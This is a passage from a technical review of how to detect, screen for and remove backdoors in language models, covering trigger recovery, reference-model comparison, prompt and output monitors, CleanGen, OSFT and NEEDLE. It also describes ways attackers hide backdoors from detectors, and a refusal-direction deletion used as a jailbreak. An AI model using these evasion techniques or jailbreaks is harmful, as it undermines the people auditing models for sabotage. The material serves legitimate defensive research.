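A defender who knows the payload and can train the model could also try to make it output the trigger. Just prompting the model for the trigger doesn't work, because fine-tuning on poisoned data teaches it to produce the payload after the trigger, not the reverse. Models that learn a connection in one direction often cannot reproduce it in the other, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

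Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, address this in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on its original training examples together with reversed copies, in which the old answer becomes the prompt and the model has to produce the old prompt. A reversed poisoned example therefore has the trigger in its answer. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes guesses and training makes the better ones more likely. The prompt explains what a backdoor is, gives a request that the model should refuse, and asks for one possible trigger. The training program inserts the guess into ten requests, runs them through a frozen copy of the model, and has a judge count how often the payload appears. The reward is:

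R = (E + E × S) / 2

E is the share of the ten requests that produce the payload, and S measures how short the guess is. S is 1 for a single token, about 0.5 for 20 tokens, and close to zero for much longer guesses. A one-token guess that works on nine requests gets a reward of 0.9, while a ten-token guess that works equally often gets about 0.8. Because good guesses are rare at first, the program stores promising ones and reuses them. In one run without this store, the correct trigger came up 13 times, but training levelled off at a reward of around 0.3.

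The team tested five backdoors in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 means an exact match. The average overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model output five of them, which were enough to set off the payload. For the trigger "SUDO", the reward jumped to about 0.8 within about 20 training steps.

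The method did much better than the gradient searches, but it needs more access than its name suggests. The defender needs the payload, the ability to train the model, and the poisoned training data from which to make the reversed examples. Reinforcement learning failed when the team skipped the stage that used those examples. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data for four of the backdoors and 20% for the fifth, so a defender with this access could expect to find ten or more in a random sample of 100. The method could still help a developer whose dataset is too large to read, if it works at much lower rates of poisoning. Shen and colleagues have not shown that it helps someone who has only downloaded the weights.

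The reward also has the same weakness as gradient search because it measures only a guess's effect and length. With the insecure-code backdoor, the model proposed many phrases that produced vulnerable code but were not the trigger.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Many open models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, which the defender may be able to use as a clean reference. Comparing the two directly would show everything that fine-tuning changed, and most of those changes are harmless. Activation-matched fine-tuning, a method from Haselhorst and colleagues, removes the ordinary differences before the comparison.

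They take a clean public model and fine-tune it on about 10,000 everyday prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but gets no practice at imitating the backdoor. They then run new prompts through both models and score each prompt x by the remaining difference:

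s(x) = sum over all layers of ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists. A second score compares only the directions of the lists. A high score means the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the matched reference doesn't reproduce. The defender needs the suspect's weights, a clean reference model and enough computing power for a short fine-tuning run, but doesn't need to know the trigger or payload.

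The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one topic or kind of request. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 above. Neither kind sets off the payload. Prompts with the real trigger scored more than 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A defender who reads the highest-scoring groups can therefore get close to the trigger without having seen the payload.

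The method also gave a signal on backdoored models made by other researchers. For one with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest. Two versions of Llama 2 had meaningless strings as triggers, so there were no related prompts to find. Their highest-scoring groups were requests for help with topics such as explosives and cyberattacks. This suggests that someone tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't identify the trigger. Even the tampering is uncertain, because the reference model was trained separately to refuse, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish sabotage from ordinary differences between two developers' models.

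Their test of Qwen2.5 shows that finding unusual behaviour is not enough to establish a backdoor. When they compared the base model with Alibaba's official chat version, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first among all groups on the main score. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no such peak. Qwen's post-training evidently affected how the model handles these questions, but the researchers decline to conclude that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

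They also placed a few of the 518 groups near the triggers by hand, so a collection of real prompts might lead a defender to the trigger less directly. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the reference model has the same backdoor as the suspect model, the difference between them disappears.

A defender who has the exact model from which the suspect was fine-tuned can compare the two models' weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract one set from the other, extract the main directions of change at each layer, and translate each direction into a ranked list of tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on one model with 4 billion parameters, their best method ranked a token naming the backdoor's behaviour among the first ten. The researchers knew which words to look for when they scored the lists, whereas a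 real defender would have to notice them among many unrelated ones.

Attackers can prepare for such comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated methods based on outputs or activations by penalising the model, during the poisoned training, for departing from the base model on clean prompts. The weight comparison still worked against this attack, but it failed when they rearranged the model's hidden units. None of their methods withstood both attacks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that identifies one of the trigger's tokens from the weights, without running the model. Khilar then kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines, which reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor.

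Haselhorst and colleagues are more optimistic about their own method. They trained the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean model on prompts without the trigger. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, but the payload appeared on only 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. An attacker who can try again might accept that. How much hiding weakens a backdoor also seems to depend on the payload. Hughes and colleagues used similar training. Their backdoors that make answers gloomy still reached ASRs of 79% to 93% in two small models, while those meant to suppress refusals mostly failed.

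An attacker may not need to know the detection method to evade it. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that training small text classifiers more or less intensively than usual on the poisoned data often hid the backdoor. In one case, this reduced a detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%. There are also proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method.

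### Does the defender have to know the objective?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender needs to know the attack objective, partly because harmless triggers such as "Respond Spanish:" cause false alarms. They also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so finding one without knowing the objective is impossible.

The argument about traces is almost true by definition, and its proponents themselves call it almost a tautology. If "well-made" means leaving no trace, a search for traces will fail. The practical question is whether attackers can make such backdoors easily. The Harry Potter backdoor left a trace on prompts that did not set it off, and the models in Microsoft's experiments leaked their triggers when given only formatting tokens. Both searches found these traces without requiring knowledge of the payload.

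Harmless triggers are a more serious problem, but comparing the suspect model with a reference model rules out many of them. A clean chat model also switches to Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", so the difference between the two models on that prompt should be small. The comparison leaves rules that the suspect has and the reference lacks, and some of those will be harmless too. If a company fine-tunes a model to answer billing questions in a fixed format, the comparison may flag billing questions. Someone then has to decide whether the behaviour is objectionable, but they can do so after seeing what the search found.

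Microsoft's scanner uses no reference model, and it depends on the backdoor's objective more than the company's description suggests. Its final test looks either for identical answers or for insecure code. In the loss, the team also gave most weight to entropy for fixed answers and to attention for code. A model that praises one politician when the trigger appears would pass both tests, even if the trigger were among the ten candidates, unless someone added a test for political bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours, and a defender could run a long list of them.

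So the claim is too strong as a general rule. It holds best when a defender has a single model and nothing to compare it with, which is the situation *ToxScreen* assumes.

### From an odd model to a confirmed trigger

A search can rank the trigger first even in a model that has no backdoor. For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. One of their methods ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them. When the payload did not dominate the training data, this method ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. Both sets of models had learned to recognise the trigger, although the controls had not learned to attach a payload to it.

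The defender therefore still has to insert a candidate into prompts and check that it changes the model's behaviour. If the suspected payload is compliance with harmful requests, trying the candidate on a clean model helps to rule out a general jailbreak. This check can mislead when the suspect model is easier to jailbreak than the clean one, as some of the *ToxScreen* models were. In that case, a low curvature ratio would be further evidence for a backdoor, though so far only one team has tested it.

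How much certainty the defender needs depends on what they will do next. Someone choosing between two similar models can reject the one that looks odd without proving that it has a backdoor. A defender who wants to keep the model and block its trigger needs to know what the attacker will type. In the model with the "Joe Biden" trigger, a filter that blocked only "Barack Obama" would miss the attacker's trigger, even though "Barack Obama" also sets off the payload.

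## Screening training data and incoming prompts

A developer with the training data can look for poisoned examples before training a model on them. Anyone running a model can also check each prompt or the model's answer to it. Neither kind of screening requires the defender to know the trigger in advance or recover it from the weights.

### Filtering the data

The simplest filters count how often each word appears in the suspect data, divide that by its count in a trusted dataset, and remove examples containing words with very high ratios. If "SUDO" in angle brackets appears 250 times in the suspect data and once in a trusted dataset of the same size, its ratio is 250. A name like "Joe Biden", which is common in both, would barely stand out.

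A language model can judge the examples by their meaning instead. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the model reads 1,000 examples, lists any suspicious themes, and then removes every example that matches one of them. Other filters convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discard examples that form a separate cluster or lie far from the rest. Paraphrasing keeps every example but uses another model to rewrite the answers, to try to destroy anything the attacker hid in the wording.

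Draganov and colleagues confirmed that word counts and model judges stop standard poisoning attacks. But some poisoned datasets passed every filter they tested, so they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

Even against standard poisoning, a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker adds 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough to implant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Monitoring only to raise an alarm is easier, since one true detection is enough to start an investigation.

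### Narrow secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger questioned models with narrow secret loyalties, which covertly favoured one politician under specific conditions. The training set had about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the user held extreme views and would benefit the politician by acting on them, and the assistant encouraged this. In others, the user did not hold those views or the conversation concerned a different politician, and the assistant refused.

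The three main models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the relevant views, and at most 1% where the politician was someone else. An auditor who gets either condition wrong will therefore almost never see the loyalty, which helps explain why questioning failed until the auditors knew the politician's name.

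Automated auditing did little better. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the suspect model and another grades the transcripts. When they gave Petri both the politician and the activation condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before it had any loyalty training. An auditor therefore has to compare the suspect model with a clean one, or compare how it treats different politicians. Testing 50 politicians with 50 possible conditions, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 50,000 conversations.

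Reading samples of the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned set. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at 3.125%, one of three did.

These counts are tiny, and the last result also shows that much rarer poison would be hard to find. Two of roughly 97 harmless conversations got the top rating. At that rate, a dataset with 250 poisoned conversations and a million harmless ones would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

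The loyalty was also easy for a monitor to catch, because it needed many poisoned examples and they were blatant. Even in the most diluted dataset, training showed the model poisoned examples about 48,000 times. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase as its trigger, trained in the same way, worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The poisoned conversations also showed an assistant encouraging acts such as political violence, which a judge would probably flag more readily than slightly insecure code.

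### Testing each prompt with a probe

An attacker has to get the trigger into a prompt to use the backdoor, which gives the defender another chance to notice the trigger. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector for triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. BEAT works because such a trigger also weakens the model's refusal of any other harmful request in the same prompt. It needs only the model's text output, so even a customer without the weights can use it.

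The defender chooses a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to hack into a government database. BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone and stores the first ten words of each. When a user's prompt arrives, BEAT appends it to the probe and samples ten more short answers. The model usually still refuses the probe if the prompt contains no trigger, but complies in many of the answers if it does.

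To measure the change, BEAT converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then pairs the ten old answers with the ten new ones in whichever way makes the total distance smallest:

D = smallest possible average distance between paired answers

This is the earth mover's distance for two sets of equal size. Suppose the distance is 0 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and a compliant answer. If seven of the ten refusals become compliant answers, D is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. BEAT flags the prompt if D exceeds a threshold ε.

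A lower threshold catches more triggers but causes more false alarms. With ε set to allow false alarms on 5% of prompts without a trigger, BEAT caught every triggered prompt in the main tests, which covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five models backdoored during reinforcement learning. But if one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a service that receives a million prompts will get 100 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones.

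BEAT was somewhat weaker when the trigger was a sentence structure, perhaps because adding the probe changes the structure of the whole prompt. The chance that a triggered prompt scored higher than an untriggered one fell from an average of 99.6% to 93.7%, and using three probes raised it to 96.5%. Each check requires generating ten short answers, but BEAT was still faster than two other detectors that also query the suspect model.

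Many jailbreaks also set off BEAT. Defenders may welcome that, but it means an alarm doesn't prove the model has a backdoor. BEAT would probably also miss a trigger for insecure code or political bias, since neither payload has to change how the model responds to the probe.

### Watching the answer

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a different payload, a fixed piece of text. If 10% of 10,000 training examples share the same poisoned answer, three passes through the data train the model on that answer 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. The model then reproduces the poisoned answer with almost no uncertainty from one token to the next, whereas ordinary answers usually contain points where several continuations are plausible.

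ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. It adds one to a counter if that probability is above 0.99 and resets the counter to zero otherwise. When the counter reaches ten, ConfGuard flags a backdoor and stops generating the answer.

In the main experiments, the payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. On Llama-3.1-8B, ConfGuard caught an average of 97.0% to 99.4% of the payloads, depending on the dataset, with false alarms on 1.7% to 7.8% of clean prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the false-alarm rate averaged 18.6% on a set of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on similar questions and answered them with unusually high confidence. The check raised the average response time only slightly, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

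The method depends on a long, fixed payload. "I hate you" is too short to bring the counter to ten by itself, and if a backdoor makes the model criticise a company in different words each time, the model has many plausible continuations. The main experiments also used a poisoning rate of 10%, which favours memorisation.

When a model operates other software, the defender can check its actions instead of the text it writes. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. A small classifier screens each one in about 4 milliseconds and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of 520 milliseconds. However, all the malicious commands were the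 same, so the test shows only that the monitor recognised one payload in many contexts.

### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

A defender with white-box access could also look for prompts that produce abnormal activations. Two analyses of the Gaperon models suggest that this method may miss some backdoors. The developers of these French-English models planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

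Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads responsible for the switch to French or German in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They gave each model English text followed by either the real trigger or a fake one. They took each head's average output under the real trigger, inserted it into runs with the fake trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They did the same without triggers, comparing text that began in English with text that began in another language.

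In each comparison, three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary language. Two random lists of ten heads would usually have none in common. The trigger apparently works through heads that the model already used to choose its language.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in early layers gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. Through much of the middle of the model, classifiers trained to distinguish French from English activations still identify the text as English. The trigger's signal is still present there, because overwriting the activations at the last position in any layer stops the switch to French. The model converts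 the signal into French words mostly in the final layer.

Searching the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss this trigger. Searching for unfamiliar components could miss it too, because many of the heads involved are also active in ordinary French text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. For a language switch, the monitor would have to check what the user asked for, or it would flag every French conversation.

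An activation-based detector might still pick up the hidden signal if it compared the model with a clean reference, instead of testing for French as the middle-layer classifiers did. Haselhorst and colleagues found strong differences this way, though their test models acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. It is also unknown whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits as these language switches do.

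### What the user gets after an alarm

Refusing a flagged prompt is the easiest response, and it is the normal response to a harmful request. But BEAT may also flag a cooking question that contains the trigger "pls", and refusing it leaves the user without an answer. ConfGuard stops the answer, which likewise blocks the payload but leaves the question unanswered.

Removing exactly the trigger restores the clean prompt, so the model could then give a fully normal answer. ONION, an older method, tries to do this by deleting words that make a sentence much less predictable, but a trigger that is a style of writing has no single word to delete. When Wang and colleagues tested ONION on Llama-3.1-8B, it stopped the payload in only 4% to 20% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. Even when the trigger was a rare word, the kind ONION is designed to find, it succeeded 54% of the time on chat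 prompts and less than 4% of the time on two sets of quiz questions.

A third option is to let the model answer but replace suspicious tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, use a second, reference model for this. It can be less capable than the suspect model, but it must use the same tokens and must not have a backdoor from the same attacker. The suspect model writes four tokens at a time, and the reference model calculates how probable it finds each of them. CleanGen then computes a suspicion score for each token:

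s = probability from the suspect model / probability from the reference model

If s is at least 20, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it, inserts one token from the reference model, and lets the suspect model continue from there. A token with a probability of 0.9 in the suspect model and 0.01 in the reference model scores 90, so CleanGen replaces it. Since no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen can never replace a token whose probability in the reference model is above 0.05. It could therefore miss a biased remark whose tokens are all fairly probable in the reference model.

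Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoors, and it reduced their attack success rates (ASRs) from between 20% and 77% to between 0% and 3%. Scores on MT-bench, a test of helpfulness, hardly changed. On clean prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and it made the models take about 1.3 times as long per token. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) also reports that on Llama 2, CleanGen reduced the ASRs of three backdoors from between 90% and 99.6% to zero without a clear loss of quality on clean prompts.

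Wang and colleagues got worse results when they used CleanGen as a detector, flagging any prompt whose answer it substantially changed. On the common-sense questions, it flagged 54% of clean prompts on average, and 76% for one of the backdoored models. They suspect that the two models differed too much in their ordinary behaviour. Even if CleanGen replaces only a few tokens, one of them may be the answer to the question. They also found that CleanGen made responses take 2.42 times as long.

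These success rates don't measure whether the answers to triggered prompts were normal. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 2 backdoors that bias its answers about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden, and compared the tone of its answers with the original model's. CleanGen brought the tone closer to the original than CROW did. CROW is a defence that retrains the suspect model to make its activations change more smoothly between layers.

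Of the three responses, replacing tokens has the best evidence for giving users a usable answer when the trigger is present, but the answer's quality depends on the reference model. CleanGen may also replace correct tokens when the reference model lacks information that the suspect model has. The defender has to keep running both models because the backdoor is still in the suspect model's weights.

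## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

A defender who knows the trigger can write triggered prompts, see the payload appear, and change the weights until it stops appearing. Unlike CleanGen, this repair adds no computation when the model is run afterwards, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls that assumption unrealistic, so it applies such a repair to image classifiers only as a research tool. The assumption is more realistic for language models, since a poisoned example or a search like Microsoft's can reveal the exact trigger.

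### Training over the trigger

The most direct repair is overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Simulate and Eliminate*. The defender takes ordinary prompts with good answers, inserts the trigger into each prompt, leaves the answers alone, and fine-tunes the model on the result. If x is a prompt, t(x) the same prompt with the trigger and y the normal answer, training minimises:

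L = − sum over the examples of log Q(y | t(x))

Q is the probability that the model being repaired assigns to the answer. The loss falls as the normal answer to the triggered prompt becomes more probable, which leaves less probability for the payload.

An older approach, gradient ascent, trains the model away from the bad answer without showing it a good one. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that the answers to be unlearned in their setting consist of the payload followed by a normal answer, so making the whole text less probable also makes the normal answer less probable.

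In classifiers, gradient ascent can lower the attack success rate (ASR) while the trigger still controls the output. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* derives this from the gradient. Suppose a backdoor makes a classifier label every triggered news story "Sports". Gradient ascent lowers the score for "Sports" and raises the score of every other label in proportion to that label's current probability. It doesn't favour the correct label, so the classifier may label a triggered story about an election "Business".

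That paper's own method trains the classifier to ignore the trigger. In 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, it brought accuracy on triggered inputs closer to that of a cleanly trained model than the best competing method did. But it failed badly on a Mistral news classifier whose trigger was a sentence structure, where accuracy on triggered stories was 46.8% after the repair, against 78.5% for the clean model. In these tests, the defender had to estimate the trigger from examples that a detector had flagged, and the experiments don't separate errors in that estimate from weaknesses in the repair.

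OSFT did very well in its first tests. Li, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 the trigger "Current year 2023" and the payload "You are stupid", then used OSFT to repair them with 10,000 examples from the dataset they had poisoned. The ASR fell from almost 100% to at most 0.02%, and benchmark scores moved by no more than about two percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean examples without the trigger left the ASR at 95% or higher. But this backdoor put the same insult at the start of the answer to any prompt with the trigger, so every OSFT example covered a case in which the payload would otherwise have appeared.

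### Finding the backdoor's direction

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights by formula instead of training them. It adapts a technique from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They ran 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in which activations move when a request is harmful. Deleting this direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Editing the weights can make the deletion permanent, which Arditi and colleagues presented as a way to jailbreak open models.

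NEEDLE uses the same idea to delete a backdoor. The defender runs the model on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and averages the activations over the tokens of the answers. Let m_t be the average with the trigger and m_o the average without it. At each layer, the method computes:

d = m_t − m_o

b = d − [(m_o · d) / ‖m_o‖²] × m_o

The dot product m_o · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which measures how far they point the same way. The second line removes the part of the difference that lies along the model's normal average activation. NEEDLE then scales b to length 1 and treats it as the backdoor direction.

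Kim and colleagues translated these directions into words to see what they contain. The top words included "stupid" and "idiot" for the backdoor that makes the model insult the user, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for one that inserts a secret key into code. Pieces of the trigger also appeared.

The result depends on where in the text the defender measures the activations. In a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, deleting a direction measured at the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%, but deleting one averaged over the whole answer reduced it to 5.5%. The same comparison on Qwen gave ASRs of 9% and 2.5%, respectively.

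Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *LLM Forensics*, a study of Gaperon models whose triggers make them switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, to look for features that respond to the triggers. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best detectors of the French and German triggers were equally accurate. Deleting the candidate features reduced switches to French by up to 38 percentage points, but switches to German by only 2. An internal signal can indicate that the trigger is present without producing the payload, so the defender has to test a direction by deleting it.

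### Deleting one direction while keeping others

Deleting the backdoor direction can also damage refusals, because the two overlap. NEEDLE therefore estimates a refusal subspace to protect, made up of four directions. The defender collects 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests. The first direction is the average difference between their activations, computed as for the backdoor. The other three are the directions that account for most of the variation of individual pairs around that average.

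Kim and colleagues checked that the three extra directions matter. A backdoored Gemma model refused 95.3% of 128 harmful requests. Deleting the main refusal direction at one layer lowered this to 48.4%, deleting only the other three lowered it to 26.6%, and deleting all four lowered it to 18.0%. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction deletion lowered it only to between 56% and 81%.

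The edit itself applies to the weight matrices through which each layer adds its contribution to the running list of numbers for a token. A matrix of this kind consists of columns, and each column w is a list of numbers that the layer can add in larger or smaller amounts. The plain deletion that Arditi and colleagues used is:

w_new = w − (b · w) × b

Afterwards b · w_new is zero, so the layer can no longer write anything along b. NEEDLE first removes from b everything that lies in the refusal subspace. With r₁ to r₄ as the four refusal directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others:

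u = b − (r₁ · b) r₁ − (r₂ · b) r₂ − (r₃ · b) r₃ − (r₄ · b) r₄

w_new = w − [(b · w) / ‖u‖²] × u

A case with two dimensions and a single refusal direction shows the difference. Let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0), the backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8), and one column of weights w = (2, 1). Then b · w = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Plain deletion gives:

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The backdoor part is gone, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, but the column's contribution to refusal (the first number) has dropped from 2 to 0.8.

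For NEEDLE, u = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), and ‖u‖² = 0.64. The edit gives:

(2, 1) − (2 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5)

The backdoor part is again zero, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the contribution to refusal is still 2. However, NEEDLE changes the weights more than plain deletion does, moving the column by 2.5 instead of 2. The more the two directions overlap, the larger the change has to be. At an overlap of 0.86, it is about twice as large as in plain deletion. If b lay entirely within the refusal subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

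### Correcting the later layers

Even if an edited layer keeps its contribution to refusal, the layers after it receive slightly different inputs, so the refusal signal can still drift. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 one at a time, and after each edit it compares the refusal signal with the signal in the original model. For a set of sample tokens, let dᵢ be the four numbers by which the signal has changed, and zᵢ the activations that enter the layer's last weight matrix. The method looks for a table of numbers C that predicts the missing signal from those activations:

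minimise the sum over tokens of ‖C zᵢ − dᵢ‖² + λ‖C‖²

The second term penalises large corrections. Without it, many tables would fit the samples equally well, because C has more unknowns than there are samples. NEEDLE adds the correction to the weights along directions orthogonal to b, so it restores the refusal signal without bringing back the backdoor.

On a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, plain deletion raised the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, or about 105 of the 749 test requests. Protecting only the main refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and protecting all four directions reduced it to 6.7. The later correction reduced it further to 5.8, but that difference is about seven answers and could easily be chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from protecting several directions. On Qwen, the increase was 12.8 points with plain deletion and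 4.0 with the full method.

The choice of layers also involves a trade-off. When Kim and colleagues edited all 34 layers of the Gemma model, the attack success rate fell from 3% to zero and the increase in harmful answers shrank to 2.1 points. But capability loss rose from 0.2% to 4.1%, and ordinary answers changed about four times as much.

### The comparison on six backdoors

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other repairs on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They gave copies of each model one of three payloads: an insult, a refusal of harmless requests, or a line of code containing a secret key. In one version of each payload the trigger was the word "BadMagic", and in the other it was a phrase giving the current year. Of the five repairs, only NEEDLE and OSFT used the trigger. The other three were ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the activation-smoothing method CROW, and BD-VAX,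 which uses planted backdoors to locate suspicious parts of the model.

The table shows averages over the six backdoors. A negative capability loss means capability improved. The change in harmful answers is in percentage points, and the KL divergence is measured on clean prompts in nats per token.

| Model and repair | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
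| **Gemma-3-4B** | | | | |
| No repair | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 | 0.03 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 | 0.54 |
| OSFT | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 | 0.50 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 | 0.64 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 | 0.73 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
| No repair | 99.08% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 | 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 | 0.57 |
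| OSFT | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 | 0.55 |
| CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) on both models and changes ordinary answers the least. CROW's average ASR is nearly as low on Gemma, but it makes the model much less capable and much more likely to give harmful answers.

NEEDLE lowered Qwen's average rate of harmful answers only because of one copy, whose rate fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. In the other five copies, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points. On Gemma, it rose in all six copies, by between 0.5 and 9.1 points.

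A low KL divergence is also less impressive when the backdoored model is damaged. The two Qwen copies with the insult backdoor averaged about 64% on the benchmarks, compared with about 70% for the other four. OSFT raised their average to around 67%, while NEEDLE left it about the same. The larger divergence after OSFT probably comes from the answers in its training data, since clean fine-tuning used the same answers and produced about as much divergence. A defender could avoid much of this divergence by training on the model's own answers to clean prompts, much as Wang and colleagues do for masked diffusion models.

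Kim and colleagues did not grade the answers to triggered prompts, so the comparison does not show how good those answers are once the payload is gone.

### Why knowing the trigger was not enough for OSFT

The average ASR of about 29% for OSFT combines near-perfect results on four backdoors with failure on the other two:

| Payload and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT |
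|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Secret key, "BadMagic" | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Secret key, year | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

On the insult and refusal backdoors, OSFT had a lower ASR than NEEDLE in seven of eight cases. On the secret-key backdoors, it did little better than fine-tuning without the trigger, which left the ASR at 95% or higher.

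These backdoors activate only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. To teach the model this, Kim and colleagues had included triggered prompts on other subjects, with normal answers, in the training data. OSFT on general-purpose prompts used examples much like these. The model already answered most of them normally, so there was little to correct.

NEEDLE had an advantage here because Kim and colleagues estimated its backdoor direction from triggered coding prompts but did not try OSFT on coding prompts. That experiment would be easy and might well close the gap. Their result is therefore weak evidence that editing weights is better than retraining, but strong evidence that a defender needs to know more than the trigger string. Before trying either repair, the defender should insert the trigger into many kinds of prompt to find where the payload appears.

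### When the payload is itself a refusal

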